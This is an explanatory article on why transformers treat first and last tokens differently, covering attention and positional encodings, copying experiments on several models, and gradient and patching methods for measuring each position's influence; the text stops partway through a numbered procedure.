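# First versus Last Tokens: Positional Asymmetry in How Transformers Copy and Retrieve

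## What does "first versus last" mean in a transformer?

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits, punctuation marks) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Most large language models are decoder-only transformers, neural networks in which each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. Position matters in these models, even though the whole prompt is available to the network at once and there is no obvious reason why the beginning or the end should count for more. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) found that Google's Gemini 1.5 named the first digit of a long sequence correctly but began to misreport the last one. The possible explanations for such a result depend on what "last" refers to, and researchers use the word for several different things.

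### One prompt, step by step

A simple tokeniser would split the prompt "Digits: 0 1 1. First?" into eight tokens: the word "Digits", a colon, three digits, a full stop, the word "First" and a question mark. (Real tokenisers are less regular. Barbero and colleagues warn that a string like "11111" may not become five separate tokens, which complicates experiments with long runs of digits.) The model replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers representing it, and then works on these eight vectors, one per position. We write n for the number of positions, so here n = 8.

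Positions exchange information only through attention. At each position the model computes three new vectors from the current one: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j gives a score s(i, j), which is high when the two vectors fit together well. A function with the name softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

A(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / (exp(s(i, 1)) + exp(s(i, 2)) + … + exp(s(i, i)))

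The weights at one position lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Suppose position 3, the digit 0, has scores of 1, 0 and 2 for "Digits", the colon and itself. The exponentials of these scores are 2.72, 1 and 7.39, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. An exponential is never zero, so every token in the sum gets some weight. Because the weights sum to 1, one token can gain weight only if others lose it.

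The sum in the formula stops at position i because of the causal mask, the rule that a position may attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) explain in *Train Short, Test Long* that the mask lets a model make a prediction at every position of a text in one pass, because no position has access to the tokens on its right. The mask also makes the two ends of the prompt different. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so it gives itself a weight of exactly 1 whatever it contains, while position 8 has to spread its weight over eight tokens. All eight positions can draw on the first token, but only position 8 can draw on the eighth.

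With the weights in hand, the layer forms a weighted sum of the values. For position 3 that is 0.24 of the value at position 1, 0.09 of the value at position 2 and 0.67 of its own. The layer then adds this sum to the vector that position 3 already had:

new vector at i = old vector at i + A(i, 1) × value at 1 + … + A(i, i) × value at i

The first term on the right is the residual path. It carries a position's representation past the layer unchanged, so attention only adds to it. A small network then processes each position separately and adds its result in the same way, and normalisation steps keep the numbers in range. Mathematical treatments often omit some of these parts. For example, *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a network with no residual path, in which each layer replaces the old vector with the weighted sum. This makes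 the mathematics tractable, but it removes the one route by which a token can keep its own content without competing for attention.

A transformer stacks L such layers, and each layer usually runs several attention computations ("heads") in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, has 16 heads per layer. Stacking layers lets information travel in several steps. In the first layer, position 5 may take in information about the 0 at position 3. In the second layer, position 8 may get that information indirectly by attending to position 5, or it may attend to position 3 directly. At every layer, information either stays at its current position or moves to a later one.

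After the last layer, the model uses only one of its eight vectors to predict the next token, the one at the final position, which in this prompt is the question mark. It compares that vector with every token in the vocabulary and applies a softmax again to get probabilities. To answer "0", the network must therefore have moved information from position 3 to position 8 in its layers. If it answers "0", that token is added at position 9, which becomes the final position for the next prediction.

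### How the network gets at word order

The score s(i, j), as described so far, does not depend on the positions of the two tokens. Without a causal mask, shuffling the other tokens would therefore leave the output at a position unchanged, as *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains. The mask alone is enough to break this symmetry. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models with no other source of order and found them competitive with standard ones. They conjecture that the models infer how many predecessors each token has. One way this could work is for position i to spread its attention evenly, so that the first token's share, 1/i, reveals i. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length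 Generalization in Transformers*, prove that there are weights with which a single layer can recover absolute positions without any encoding, but this does not show that training finds them.

Most models still use an explicit positional encoding. Early designs added a position-specific vector to each token vector. Two later methods modify the attention scores instead.

ALiBi (Press et al.) favours recent tokens by subtracting a penalty that grows with distance. The score s(i, j) becomes s(i, j) − m(i − j), where the slope m differs from head to head and stays fixed during training. With eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256, so the preference is strong in some heads and barely noticeable in others. For a token ten places back, the steepest slope lowers the score by 5, which cuts its exponential to less than one hundredth of its original value. The gentlest slope cuts the exponential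 by only about 4 per cent.

*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced RoPE (rotary position embedding), which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair turns by one radian per position, placing the query at position 5 and the key at position 3 changes the angle between their arrows by two radians, as does placing them at 105 and 103. Position therefore affects the attention score only through the distance between the tokens. Different pairs turn at different speeds, from one radian per token down to about a ten-thousandth of that in the standard setting. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes RoPE as a core component of modern transformers.

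RoPE makes attention decay with distance only under narrow conditions, although Su and colleagues listed this decay among its properties. In *Round and Round We Go!*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) show that the decay appears when queries and keys are constant vectors and disappears when they are random ones. They also prove that for any query and any chosen distance, there is a key that makes the attention weight peak at exactly that distance. *LLM Biases* (2026) concludes from the formula that, without further restrictions, the position RoPE favours depends on the contents of the query and key as well as on how far apart they are. In the small models that Kazemnejad and colleagues trained, ALiBi encouraged attention to recent positions, while RoPE encouraged attention to no particular ones. Training may well produce a preference for late tokens in a RoPE model, but the preference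 does not follow from the encoding, so it has to be measured.

### Four comparisons

In a transformer, "first versus last" can mean at least four things. The string k 4 m 7 k 9 p 2 illustrates three of them.

| What varies | Example question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item of a list | Which item comes first, or last, in the string? | k | 2 |
| Place of a fact in a long context | What notice period does a 60-page lease require? | the clause is on page 2 | the clause is on page 59 |
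| Occurrence of a repeated token | What follows the first k, or the last k? | 4 | 9 |
| Side of a match | What stands to the left, or to the right, of m? | 4 | 7 |

In the first comparison, the network has to find an item by its position at the start or end of a list. The item's content doesn't help the network find it. The digit experiment with Gemini is an example.

In the lease example, by contrast, the question identifies the clause by its subject, and the page number is a nuisance variable that the experimenter changes. The results form a curve over many placements rather than a pair of numbers. An advantage for early positions is called primacy, and an advantage for late ones is called recency; a model can show both. The best-known pattern in this literature is "lost in the middle", which Wu and colleagues summarise as markedly worse retrieval for information in the middle of the input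 than at its beginning or end.

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) studies the other two comparisons, in which the network finds its target by matching a token. When the token occurs twice, as k does, both occurrences match equally well, so the network needs another way to choose between them. The causal mask lets the second k attend to the first, but not the reverse. The network can therefore mark the second k as a repeat at that position, while nothing at the first k's position can reveal whether another k will follow. When the token occurs once, as m does, the network only has to choose which neighbour to return.

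An explanation of one of these gaps need not explain the others, and Veitsman and colleagues supply a clear case. They use a restricted programming language as a yardstick: if a program in it solves a task, a decoder-only transformer can, under a formal model of training, learn the task and carry it over to longer inputs. They prove that such a program exists for retrieval after the first occurrence and that none exists for retrieval after the last. For left and right they find no difference at all. (The formal guarantee covers models with absolute encodings or none, though their own experiments with RoPE agree with it.)

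Pretrained models behave differently. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, on strings of 10 to 50 tokens, returning the token to the right of a given token was consistently easier than returning the one to its left. Retrieval was generally hard when the given token was repeated, and using its first occurrence was not as easy as the theory would suggest. One proposed explanation for the left–right gap is that pretraining produces more induction heads than heads that copy the preceding token. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives the standard example: if the current symbol is A and a B followed the previous A, predict B.

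A general advantage for early tokens could not produce this gap, because it would, if anything, favour the left neighbour of m over the right. Recency would favour the right neighbour, but the two are only two places apart in a string of 50, so its effect should be small. Conversely, a surplus of induction heads does not directly explain why a model should misread the end of a list, where the question supplies no token to match.

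### The last item is not the final position

The last item of a list can also be confused with the last token of the prompt. Suppose a user asks a chat model for the last digit of 1 1 1 0. The table shows the whole input, with each word, digit, punctuation mark and chat marker counted as one token and line breaks left out. The chat markers follow Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*, the documentation for a family of open models.

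| Position | Content | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | a marker that opens a turn; the word "user" | chat formatting |
| 3–4 | Sequence : | introduction |
| 5–7 | 1 1 1 | list |
| 8 | **0** | **last item of the list** |
| 9–15 | . What is its last digit ? | question |
| 16–17 | a marker that closes the turn; a marker that opens the next | chat formatting |
| 18 | the word "model" | **final position** |

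The 0 sits at position 8, ten places before the position that yields the answer. Putting the question first and the list last shortens this distance, but three formatting tokens still follow the 0. Earlier Gemma models use different text for the markers, but the example prompt in Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* also ends with the opening of the model's turn.

The order of the list and the question also matters. In the marked-up prompt, the 0 cannot attend to the question that follows it, so its representation in every layer is the same whether the user asks for the last digit, the first digit or the sum. Later positions have to retrieve the digit. If the question comes first, the digits can attend to it, and the network can begin to single out the right one while it is still processing the list. In the digit experiment, Barbero and colleagues mainly placed the question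 after the sequence, but they also tested prompts with the sequence last.

The distinction also limits what a theorem about "the last token" can explain. Only the token at position n has a residual path through all L layers to the output. In the marked-up prompt that token is the word "model", so information about the 0 must pass through attention at least once to reach the output. Proofs often treat the simpler case of a bare sequence whose last digit is also its final token. Applying such a result to the chat prompt requires an additional argument about how information gets from position 8 to position 18.

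## Do models copy the first item more reliably than the last?

In a 2024 result, Gemini 1.5 copied the first item more reliably than the last on one kind of string. A search of the literature up to October 2026 found no direct replication on a newer model. Several later experiments are similar, but most of them change more than the item's position. In the one that changes the least, one model does better with the item first and two do better with it last.

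### The Gemini 1.5 experiment

Barbero and colleagues chose the simplest copying task they could, returning a single token from the prompt. They asked only about the two ends of a sequence, because most frontier models have no absolute position information and would struggle to return, say, the 40th item. One string was a run of ones with a 0 at the end (1...10), and the other had the 0 at the start (01...1). The correct answer was 0 in both cases, and the researchers increased only the number of ones.

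The prompt consisted of "Consider the following sequence:", the string, the question "What is the last digit in this sequence?", and an instruction to reply with "The answer to your question is:" followed by the answer. The appendix gives the wording only for the last digit, and the version for the first digit presumably differs by one word. This format leaves the model little room to work through the string before answering. Barbero and colleagues did try prompting for step-by-step reasoning, but on counting tasks.

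Gemini did considerably better on the first digit. When asked for the last digit, it began to incorrectly answer "one" at only 300 elements. The results are plotted without a table of accuracies, so 300 is the approximate length at which errors start and doesn't measure how often they occur.

Adding the hint "It's not necessarily a 1, check carefully" to the prompt made the task easier, and so did replacing the constant run of ones with alternating ones and zeros.

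As a third change, Barbero and colleagues ran two prompts that end with the string. One gives the question first and the formatting instruction second, and the other reverses them. The wording affected accuracy, but Gemini eventually failed with both, so the errors persist even when the digits can attend to the question. Both prompts ask for the last digit, however, so they don't show whether the gap between first and last remains when the string comes last.

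Barbero and colleagues interpret these results as a kind of vanishing information, in which the single 0 gets lost as the ones multiply and dominate the sequence. They attribute the first digit's advantage to the larger number of paths from early tokens to the output.

A model can give a wrong answer even when its internal vectors still encode the right one. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) studied small Llama and Qwen models that miscount how often a word repeats in a list. Simple classifiers could decode the correct count from the models' internal vectors at every layer after the first embedding step. The error came from a late block, at roughly 85 to 93 per cent of the network's depth, which overwrote the correct count with a fixed wrong one. Venkatesh did not find this effect for repeated digits, so it cannot simply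 explain Gemini's mistakes, but the Gemini experiment looks only at answers and could not detect a failure of this kind.

### What the two conditions have in common

The table shows what stays fixed and what varies between the two conditions for a string of 300 digits, assuming each digit is one token and the question follows the string.

| | First digit of 01...1 | Last digit of 1...10 |
|---|---|---|
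| Correct answer | 0 | 0 |
| Number of ones | 299 | 299 |
| Digits between the 0 and the question | 299 | none |
| Other digits the 0 can attend to | none | 299 ones |
| Text that marks the 0 as first or last | before the 0 | after the 0 |

If anything, the difference in distance makes the result more surprising. The last 0 is right next to the question, so a preference for nearby tokens should have helped the model find it.

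The other two differences work against the last digit. In every layer, the last 0 may take in information from 299 ones, and its vector may come to resemble theirs, while the first 0 can take in information only from the opening words of the prompt. The network can also identify the first 0 as the first digit at its own position, because the words "Consider the following sequence:" precede it. The causal mask blocks information about what follows the last 0, so the network can identify it as the last digit only from a later position, by attending from the punctuation that follows to the token just before it.

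So the experiment compares two somewhat different retrieval problems, and position in the prompt is only one of the things that distinguish them.

### Guesses, tokens and sample size

A model that fails to read the digit still has to answer, and in a string of 299 ones the obvious guess is 1. This affects how to interpret the hint and the alternating digits. Suppose a model reads the digit correctly on half of the prompts and guesses on the rest. If it always guesses the most common digit in the string, its accuracy is 50 per cent. The hint may change those guesses to zeros, which would raise accuracy to 100 per cent with no improvement in reading. In an alternating string neither digit is more common, so about half of the guesses are right and accuracy is about 75 per cent.

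Guessing could therefore produce both improvements. It explains the gap between first and last less easily, because ones dominate the string equally in both conditions. To produce that gap, the model would have to guess 1 more readily when the question is about the last digit, or fail to read the last digit more often than the first. Barbero and colleagues favour the second explanation.

Testing strings made entirely of ones would help separate these possibilities. The correct answer would be 1, so a hint that only changes the model's guesses should cause errors. Barbero and colleagues report no such control, and a model that always answered 0 would get a perfect score in their main comparison.

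Tokenisation is another complication. Suppose a tokeniser grouped digits in threes from the left. The last token of 1...10 would be "110" at a length of 300 but "0" at a length of 301, while the first token of 01...1 would be "011" at both lengths. The model's task would then change with the string's exact length at the end of the string but not at the start. Barbero and colleagues write that they tried to mitigate the effects of tokenisation, but they do not describe how.

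The comparison of first and last digits is also based on little data. It covers one model, Gemini 1.5. The paper also uses Gemma 7B, but for counting tests and measurements of internal vectors. Barbero and colleagues do not report the number of trials for the copying plots, and more trials would have added less than usual because each combination of length and condition gives only one string. For example, only one string has 299 ones followed by a 0. Repeating that prompt a hundred times would measure the randomness in the model's sampling, but not how the model handles other strings of that length.

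Even with these caveats, a frontier model in 2024 did misreport a digit directly in front of the question, and it had less trouble with one 299 places further back. But this is a striking example from a single model, and it doesn't show how large positional effects are in general.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

Most of these differences are easy to remove. An experimenter can use a list of 300 single-token items and a neutral passage of 299 tokens, placing the passage before the list when asking for the first item and between the list and the question when asking for the last. Both prompts then have the same length, and the target is at position 300 in each, with 299 tokens between it and the question. Any remaining gap must come from the target's role in the list or from what surrounds it. To measure the effect of position itself, the experimenter would instead keep asking for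 the last item and move the whole list earlier or later in the prompt.

The target digit should be 0 in half of the strings and 1 in the other half, and it should only sometimes match the most common digit in the string. The filler should also vary, so that there are many different strings of each length.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, show how to do much of this, although they study how models copy whole strings and do not compare the two ends. For one set of strings, they draw one symbol's share from seven values between 5 and 95 per cent. They use the letters "a" and "b" because every tokeniser in their evaluation treats each as one token. For strings of zeros and ones, they switch to "000" and "111" where a tokeniser tends to merge neighbouring digits. They test 50 strings in each length range. Asking "What is the first (or last) symbol?"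 about the same strings would be a good replication of the Gemini experiment.

### Tests on newer models

Models had trouble copying runs of identical characters before Gemini 1.5 and still do. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) describes a fine-tuned T5, an earlier Google model, that copied random numbers of up to seven digits well, but its accuracy fell below 80 per cent on numbers made of one digit repeated five times. The paper's explanation is that a model can usually locate the next digit to copy by comparing the previous few, which fails when they are all the same. In *Copying Under Repetition* (2026), Qwen3.5 wrote too many characters, too few or none when copying strings of 300 identical characters, and *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) finds silent errors beyond a few hundred repeated items when a model copies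 a sequence into a tool call. These tests score the copy as a whole, so they don't show whether the end is less accurate than the beginning.

The "repeated words" task in *Context Rot* (2025), a report by Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, varies the position of one odd word. The model has to reproduce exactly a text that repeats a word such as "apple" many times, with a single variant such as "apples" somewhere in it. The texts ran from 25 to 10,000 words. Chroma used seven pairs of words and tested 1,090 combinations of length and position for each, a far larger experiment than the one with Gemini 1.5. Claude and GPT models were most likely to put the odd word in the right place when it came near the beginning. Chroma notes that for the Claude models this held especially for long inputs.

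This looks like the Gemini result on a larger scale, but the scoring favours early positions. To put "apples" in place 9,000, a model must first write "apple" exactly 8,999 times, compared with nine times for place 10, and one extra or missing word makes the position wrong. Models also often repeated the common word until they ran out of output tokens. They could therefore miss a late odd word because they miscounted, even if they could easily find it in the input. When Chroma hid a sentence in ordinary text and asked a question about it, the sentence's position made no notable difference.

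In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of 5, 10 or 20 letters or words and asked for a single item by its position, such as the third from the beginning or the second from the end. Three worked examples preceded each question, and by default the models answered without intermediate reasoning. On lists of 20, the smallest Qwen3.5 model (2 billion parameters) was right 22.9 per cent of the time when counting from the beginning and 5.8 per cent when counting from the end, close to the 5 per cent expected from guessing among the items at random. For the 9-billion model, the figures were 83.9 and 16.1 per cent. The larger model was much better at counting from the beginning but only slightly better at counting from the end, although it reported the length of such lists correctly every time.

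These numbers average over every valid offset, so both conditions cover the same items and differ only in the wording used to identify them. In a twenty-item list, for example, the twentieth from the end is the first item. The numbers therefore don't show that the end of a list is harder to read than the beginning. Claude Opus 4.6 usually failed when Zhang and colleagues showed it a piece of code with two branches and asked for the second-to-last. That branch is the first one, so a weakness for late positions cannot be the reason.

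Zhang and colleagues suspect that models keep track of each item's number from the beginning, which they can look up directly, whereas counting from the end requires a subtraction. That may be right, but Gemini 1.5 got the very last item wrong, and a request for that item involves no subtraction. The paper shows accuracy for the last item only as a point in its plots, and the percentages above combine it with the other offsets.

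Two further results suggest that the problem is less fixed than it appears when models answer directly and without fine-tuning. With up to 256 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's average over four such tasks rose from 63 to 94 per cent, mostly through gains on the backward ones, though reasoning did little for the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models. After fine-tuning on lists and code with many backward questions, Qwen3.5-4B improved from 17 to 71 per cent at evaluating Python expressions that index a list from the end, and from 93 to 99 per cent at those that index it from the start. (Zhang and colleagues give 20 test examples for each type, but these percentages are not multiples of five, so they must be based on a different number.) This training should not have helped so much if the architecture itself prevented models from counting backwards in short lists. The Gemini experiment used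 strings of hundreds of digits, and there is no comparable training result here for strings that long.

Two other experiments vary the position of an item that the model must recognise by its content. *TimeStampEval* (2025) tests search in long transcripts, and models consistently did worst when the item was in the last third. GPT-5 mini fell to 63.3 per cent there when the query came before the transcript and to 48.3 per cent when it came after. However, much of the average gap between the first and last thirds came from one small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose gap ranged from 17 to 57 percentage points depending on the format.

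*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) has the best-controlled comparison. Three "decision models" had to pick the right software tool for each of 2,795 queries from a list of ten tools followed by the option "None". The correct tool was either first or tenth, and the other nine tools were the same and in the same order in both conditions.

| Model | Correct tool first | Correct tool tenth |
|---|---|---|
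| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 80% | 67% |
| Jev | 78% | 80% |
| Liquid d1 | 69% | 74% |

With this many queries, the standard error of each figure is below one percentage point, so the 13-point drop for GPT-6 Luna Decisions and the gain for Liquid d1 are not noise. The gain for Jev is small enough to be doubtful. Of these current models, GPT-6 Luna Decisions has a clear advantage for the first item, and Liquid d1 has a smaller advantage for the last. All three models received the same lists, so the difference in direction must come from the models themselves. We can't infer from the table how these models would handle Gemini's 300 digits, because choosing a tool by its description is a different task from copying a digit, and ten options are a short list.

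## How do gradients and deletions measure what each position contributes?

Researchers with access to a model's weights can learn more about what went wrong inside it than they could from a wrong answer alone. They change the input at one position and measure how much the output at the final position changes, which is that position's influence. A plot of influence against position, scaled so that the values sum to 1, is an influence profile. The change to the input can be tiny, in which case its effect is a derivative, or it can replace the whole token. The two measurements often agree, but a token can have a derivative close to zero even when removing it would change the answer.

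### One backward pass for all positions

Let x(i) be the embedding at position i, the vector that stands for the token before the first layer, and let y be the vector at the final position after the last layer and the final normalisation. Both vectors contain d numbers, where d is often several thousand. The input-output Jacobian at position i is a d × d table of derivatives:

J(i) = ∂y / ∂x(i)

Each entry of J(i) is the rate at which one number in y changes as one number in x(i) increases, so adding a small vector δ to the embedding x(i) changes y by approximately J(i)δ.

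Barbero and colleagues base part of their theory of copying errors on this derivative. They borrow it from research on graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph. In those networks, a shrinking derivative is a common sign of over-squashing, a loss of sensitivity to an input because its information must pass through too few or too weak routes. Barbero and colleagues prove an upper bound on the derivative's size but leave measuring over-squashing directly to future work.

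Computing the whole table is expensive. A backward pass applies the chain rule from one output number back to the inputs, so d output numbers require d passes. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, avoid this by choosing a single number as the target. They pick a direction v in the space of output vectors and differentiate v·y. The gradient at position i is then vᵀJ(i), a vector-Jacobian product, and its length is the influence score:

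influence(i) = ‖vᵀJ(i)‖

One backward pass applies the chain rule through every position back to the embeddings, so it gives the scores for the whole prompt. In one reported example, this pass took 0.027 seconds, less than half as long as the forward pass.

The choice of v determines what the scores describe. A token's logit, its value before the final softmax, is the dot product of y with a vector for that token. For the digit task, v could be the vector for "0" minus the vector for "1", so that the target is the difference between the two logits. Anything in the prompt that raises both logits equally then cancels out. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends logit differences for this reason.

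The length of the gradient is a sensible score because, as Liu and colleagues prove, it equals the largest change in the target, per unit of movement, that any small change to the embedding can cause. If embeddings had only two numbers and vᵀJ(i) were (3, 4), for example, the score would be 5. Moving the embedding by 0.01 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) would change the target by 0.01 × (3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8) = 0.05, which is 5 per unit of movement. No other move of that length would have a larger effect, and a move in the direction (0.8, −0.6) would have none.

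The score is therefore a maximum over all directions, most of which lead to no real token. Replacing a 0 with a 1 moves the embedding only along the difference between the two tokens' embeddings. The dot product of the gradient with that difference estimates the effect of the swap, and it can be small even when the gradient is large. The estimate also assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant over the whole step, which it may not.

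### Saturation

The gradient is especially misleading when the target is a probability and the model is confident. Suppose only "0" and "1" are plausible answers, and let m be the logit of "0" minus the logit of "1". The probability of "0" is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), and its derivative with respect to m is p(1 − p).

| Margin m | Probability p of "0" | Gradient factor p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
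| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

Now suppose the margin is 10 and the last digit contributes 12 to it. Without that digit, the margin would be −2, the probability of "0" would fall to 0.12, and the model would answer "1". Yet at a margin of 10, the gradient of the probability is about 5,500 times smaller than at a margin of 0, given the same gradient of the margin. A researcher who looked only at the gradient of the probability would conclude that the digit hardly matters.

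Using the margin as the target removes this factor, but the network can also be flat further inside. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although the input has raised the output by 1 compared with x = 0. Attention weights flatten in a similar way, because the derivative of a weight A with respect to its own score is A(1 − A). Once a head gives 0.9999 of its attention to the right digit, small changes in that score barely alter the weight. (The digit's content still passes through the head, so its total influence need not vanish.)

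Saturation also affects averages over many prompts. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) take the gradient of the predicted token's probability, average its length at each position over a corpus, and only then scale the results to sum to 1. With a full vocabulary, the gradient is still p(1 − p) times the difference between the gradient of the token's logit and a weighted average of the gradients of its rivals' logits, so uncertain predictions count for more in the average.

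Two prompts with two positions each show the effect. In the first prompt, the margin is 10 and its gradients have lengths 1 at the first position and 9 at the second. In the second prompt, the margin is 0 and the lengths are 9 and 1. Averaging the margin gradients gives both positions the same influence. Averaging the probability gradients gives the first position 90 per cent of the influence, because the prompt on which the model is confident gets almost no weight. In real text, a model completing a common phrase is usually confident and may depend mostly on the last few tokens, so averaging probability gradients could understate the influence of late positions.

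Scaling each prompt's scores to sum to 1 before averaging would give all prompts equal weight. This has a drawback too, since a prompt in which no position has much effect would count as much as any other.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues address flat regions by adding up gradients along a path instead of taking one at the end. They choose a baseline input x′, which stands for the absence of information, and move in a straight line from x′ to the real input x. If k indexes the individual numbers in the input and F is the target, the integrated gradient is

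IG(k) = (x(k) − x′(k)) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(k) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

In the flat example with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is how much the function rose.

This agreement is an instance of completeness, the property that the integrated gradients of all inputs sum to F(x) − F(x′). In practice, a sum over steps approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5 per cent, and they recommend checking that the attributions sum to approximately F(x) − F(x′).

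If the baseline differs from the real prompt at only one position, completeness means that position's attribution must equal the effect of the replacement. If they differ at several positions, completeness fixes the total but not how to divide it. Take the function min(a, b), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, a is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients assign the whole increase to a and nothing to b. A rival method that changes the inputs one at a time and averages over the possible orders assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. They prove that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs consider only a class of methods chosen in advance,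 so the method still depends on assumptions.

For integrated gradients on text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every embedding is zero, though they acknowledge that this is not a valid input to a text network. In current language models, this baseline distorts the comparison between early and late tokens. Liu and colleagues found that gradients on the path near the baseline, for example at α = 0.01, were very large and concentrated on the earliest positions, with scores falling roughly exponentially along the prompt. They attribute this to attention sinks, tokens (usually the first) that receive much attention whatever their content. These large gradients dominate the integral. In one prompt, the ordinary gradient traced the prediction "liberal" mainly to the word "Columbia", while integrated gradients shifted so much weight to the opening tokens that they obscured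 the contribution of "Columbia". An early peak in integrated gradients may therefore reflect the path more than the model's behaviour on the real prompt.

### Replacing a token

Blank-out avoids derivatives altogether. The researcher replaces one token, runs the model again, and records how much the target changes. Herasimchyk and colleagues use a version that sets the embedding at position j to zero and leaves all other positions where they are:

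blank-out(j) = |logit of the original prediction − its logit with embedding j at zero|

Leaving a gap where the token was keeps the prompt the same length and every later token in its original position. Each position tested requires its own forward pass, so a prompt with 300 positions needs 300 extra passes.

The result of deleting a token depends on what replaces it. Replacing the last 0 with a 1 tests whether the model distinguishes these two digits. Replacing it with a zero vector gives the model an input that never appeared in training, which can change the output by itself. Liu and colleagues ranked tokens by influence, replaced the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent, and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. For Gemma-3 1B, on passages whose last word depends on distant context, zero vectors gave a combined drop of 1.67 for tokens chosen by one of their gradient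 scores, four times the 0.42 for random tokens. With a padding token as the replacement, the drops were 0.80 and 0.63, a ratio of only 1.3. For Llama and Qwen models, the same score did far better than chance with both replacements.

These tests also show that gradients help predict the effect of deletion, at least when used to pick out a group of important tokens. They don't show that equal scores at positions 1 and 300 are comparable. The best gradient method also depends on the test. On translation with Gemma-3 4B, integrated gradients beat all the alternatives when zeros replaced the deleted tokens.

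Redundancy creates a different problem because it can hide a position's contribution. If a lease states the notice period twice, blanking out either statement may change nothing, because the other remains. In a string of 299 ones and a single 0, blanking out a single 1 should have little effect even if the ones together pull the model towards "1". Components inside the network can also compensate for one another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe "backup" attention heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual head. In a case they cite, the backup restored about 70 per cent of the lost contribution, so the measured effect was less than a third of the real one.

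### Activation patching

Blanking out a token can show that it matters, but not where in the network its information travels or gets lost. Activation patching can show this by copying vectors from one run into another. To study the last digit, a researcher could run the model on the strings 1...10 and 1...11, which have the same length and differ only in that digit.

1. Run the model on 1...11 and save the vector at every position after every layer.
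2. Run it on 1...10, but overwrite the vector at one position, after one layer, with the saved one.
3. Record how far the margin between "0" and "1" moves towards "1".
4. Repeat for the other positions and layers.

Patching any position before the last digit changes nothing, because the causal mask makes those vectors identical in the two runs. Overwriting the embedding at the last digit's position is the same as replacing the digit. In later layers, patching should stop having an effect there and start having one at the positions that have picked up the information, and eventually at the final position. If patching has no effect at any position after some layer, the model has lost the distinction between the two inputs by then.

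Copying vectors from the altered prompt into the original, as here, tests which ones are necessary for the original answer, while copying them from the original into the altered prompt tests which are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. If the network needs two pieces of information, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one does not repair it. If either piece is enough, restoring one repairs the answer, but corrupting only one does no damage.

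Patching usually disturbs the network less than inserting zeros does, because it inserts vectors that the model computed from a natural prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, describes zeros as out-of-distribution by construction. However, patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts. A component that recognises the string as a list of digits would not show up in this experiment, since both strings are lists of digits.

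The choice of target affects the result here too. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched GPT-2 XL at different token positions while it recalled facts. The relative effect at the last token of the fact's subject was 4.33 when the target was a probability and 1.22 when it was a logit difference, so the same intervention could make that position look dominant or only slightly more important.

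### From single scores to an influence profile

Rotating the same words through every position separates the influence of a position from the influence of the word in it, which a single prompt can't do. Suppose three words have strengths of 1, 2 and 6, three positions have strengths of 3, 1 and 2, and influence is word strength times position strength.

| Order of the words | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
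|---|---|---|---|
| A B C | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| B C A | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| C A B | 18 | 1 | 4 |
| **Average** | **9** | **3** | **6** |
| **Profile** | **0.50** | **0.17** | **0.33** |

In the first order alone, the last position seems to have 71 per cent of the influence because the strongest word is there. Averaging over all three orders recovers the true ratio of 3 : 1 : 2. Real models don't simply multiply word strength by position strength, but each word still appears once in each position, so no position benefits from having stronger words.

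A full measurement could go as follows.

1. Choose the target, preferably a logit difference, and keep its definition fixed across prompts.
2. Write many lists of single-token items and put each list into all its rotations.
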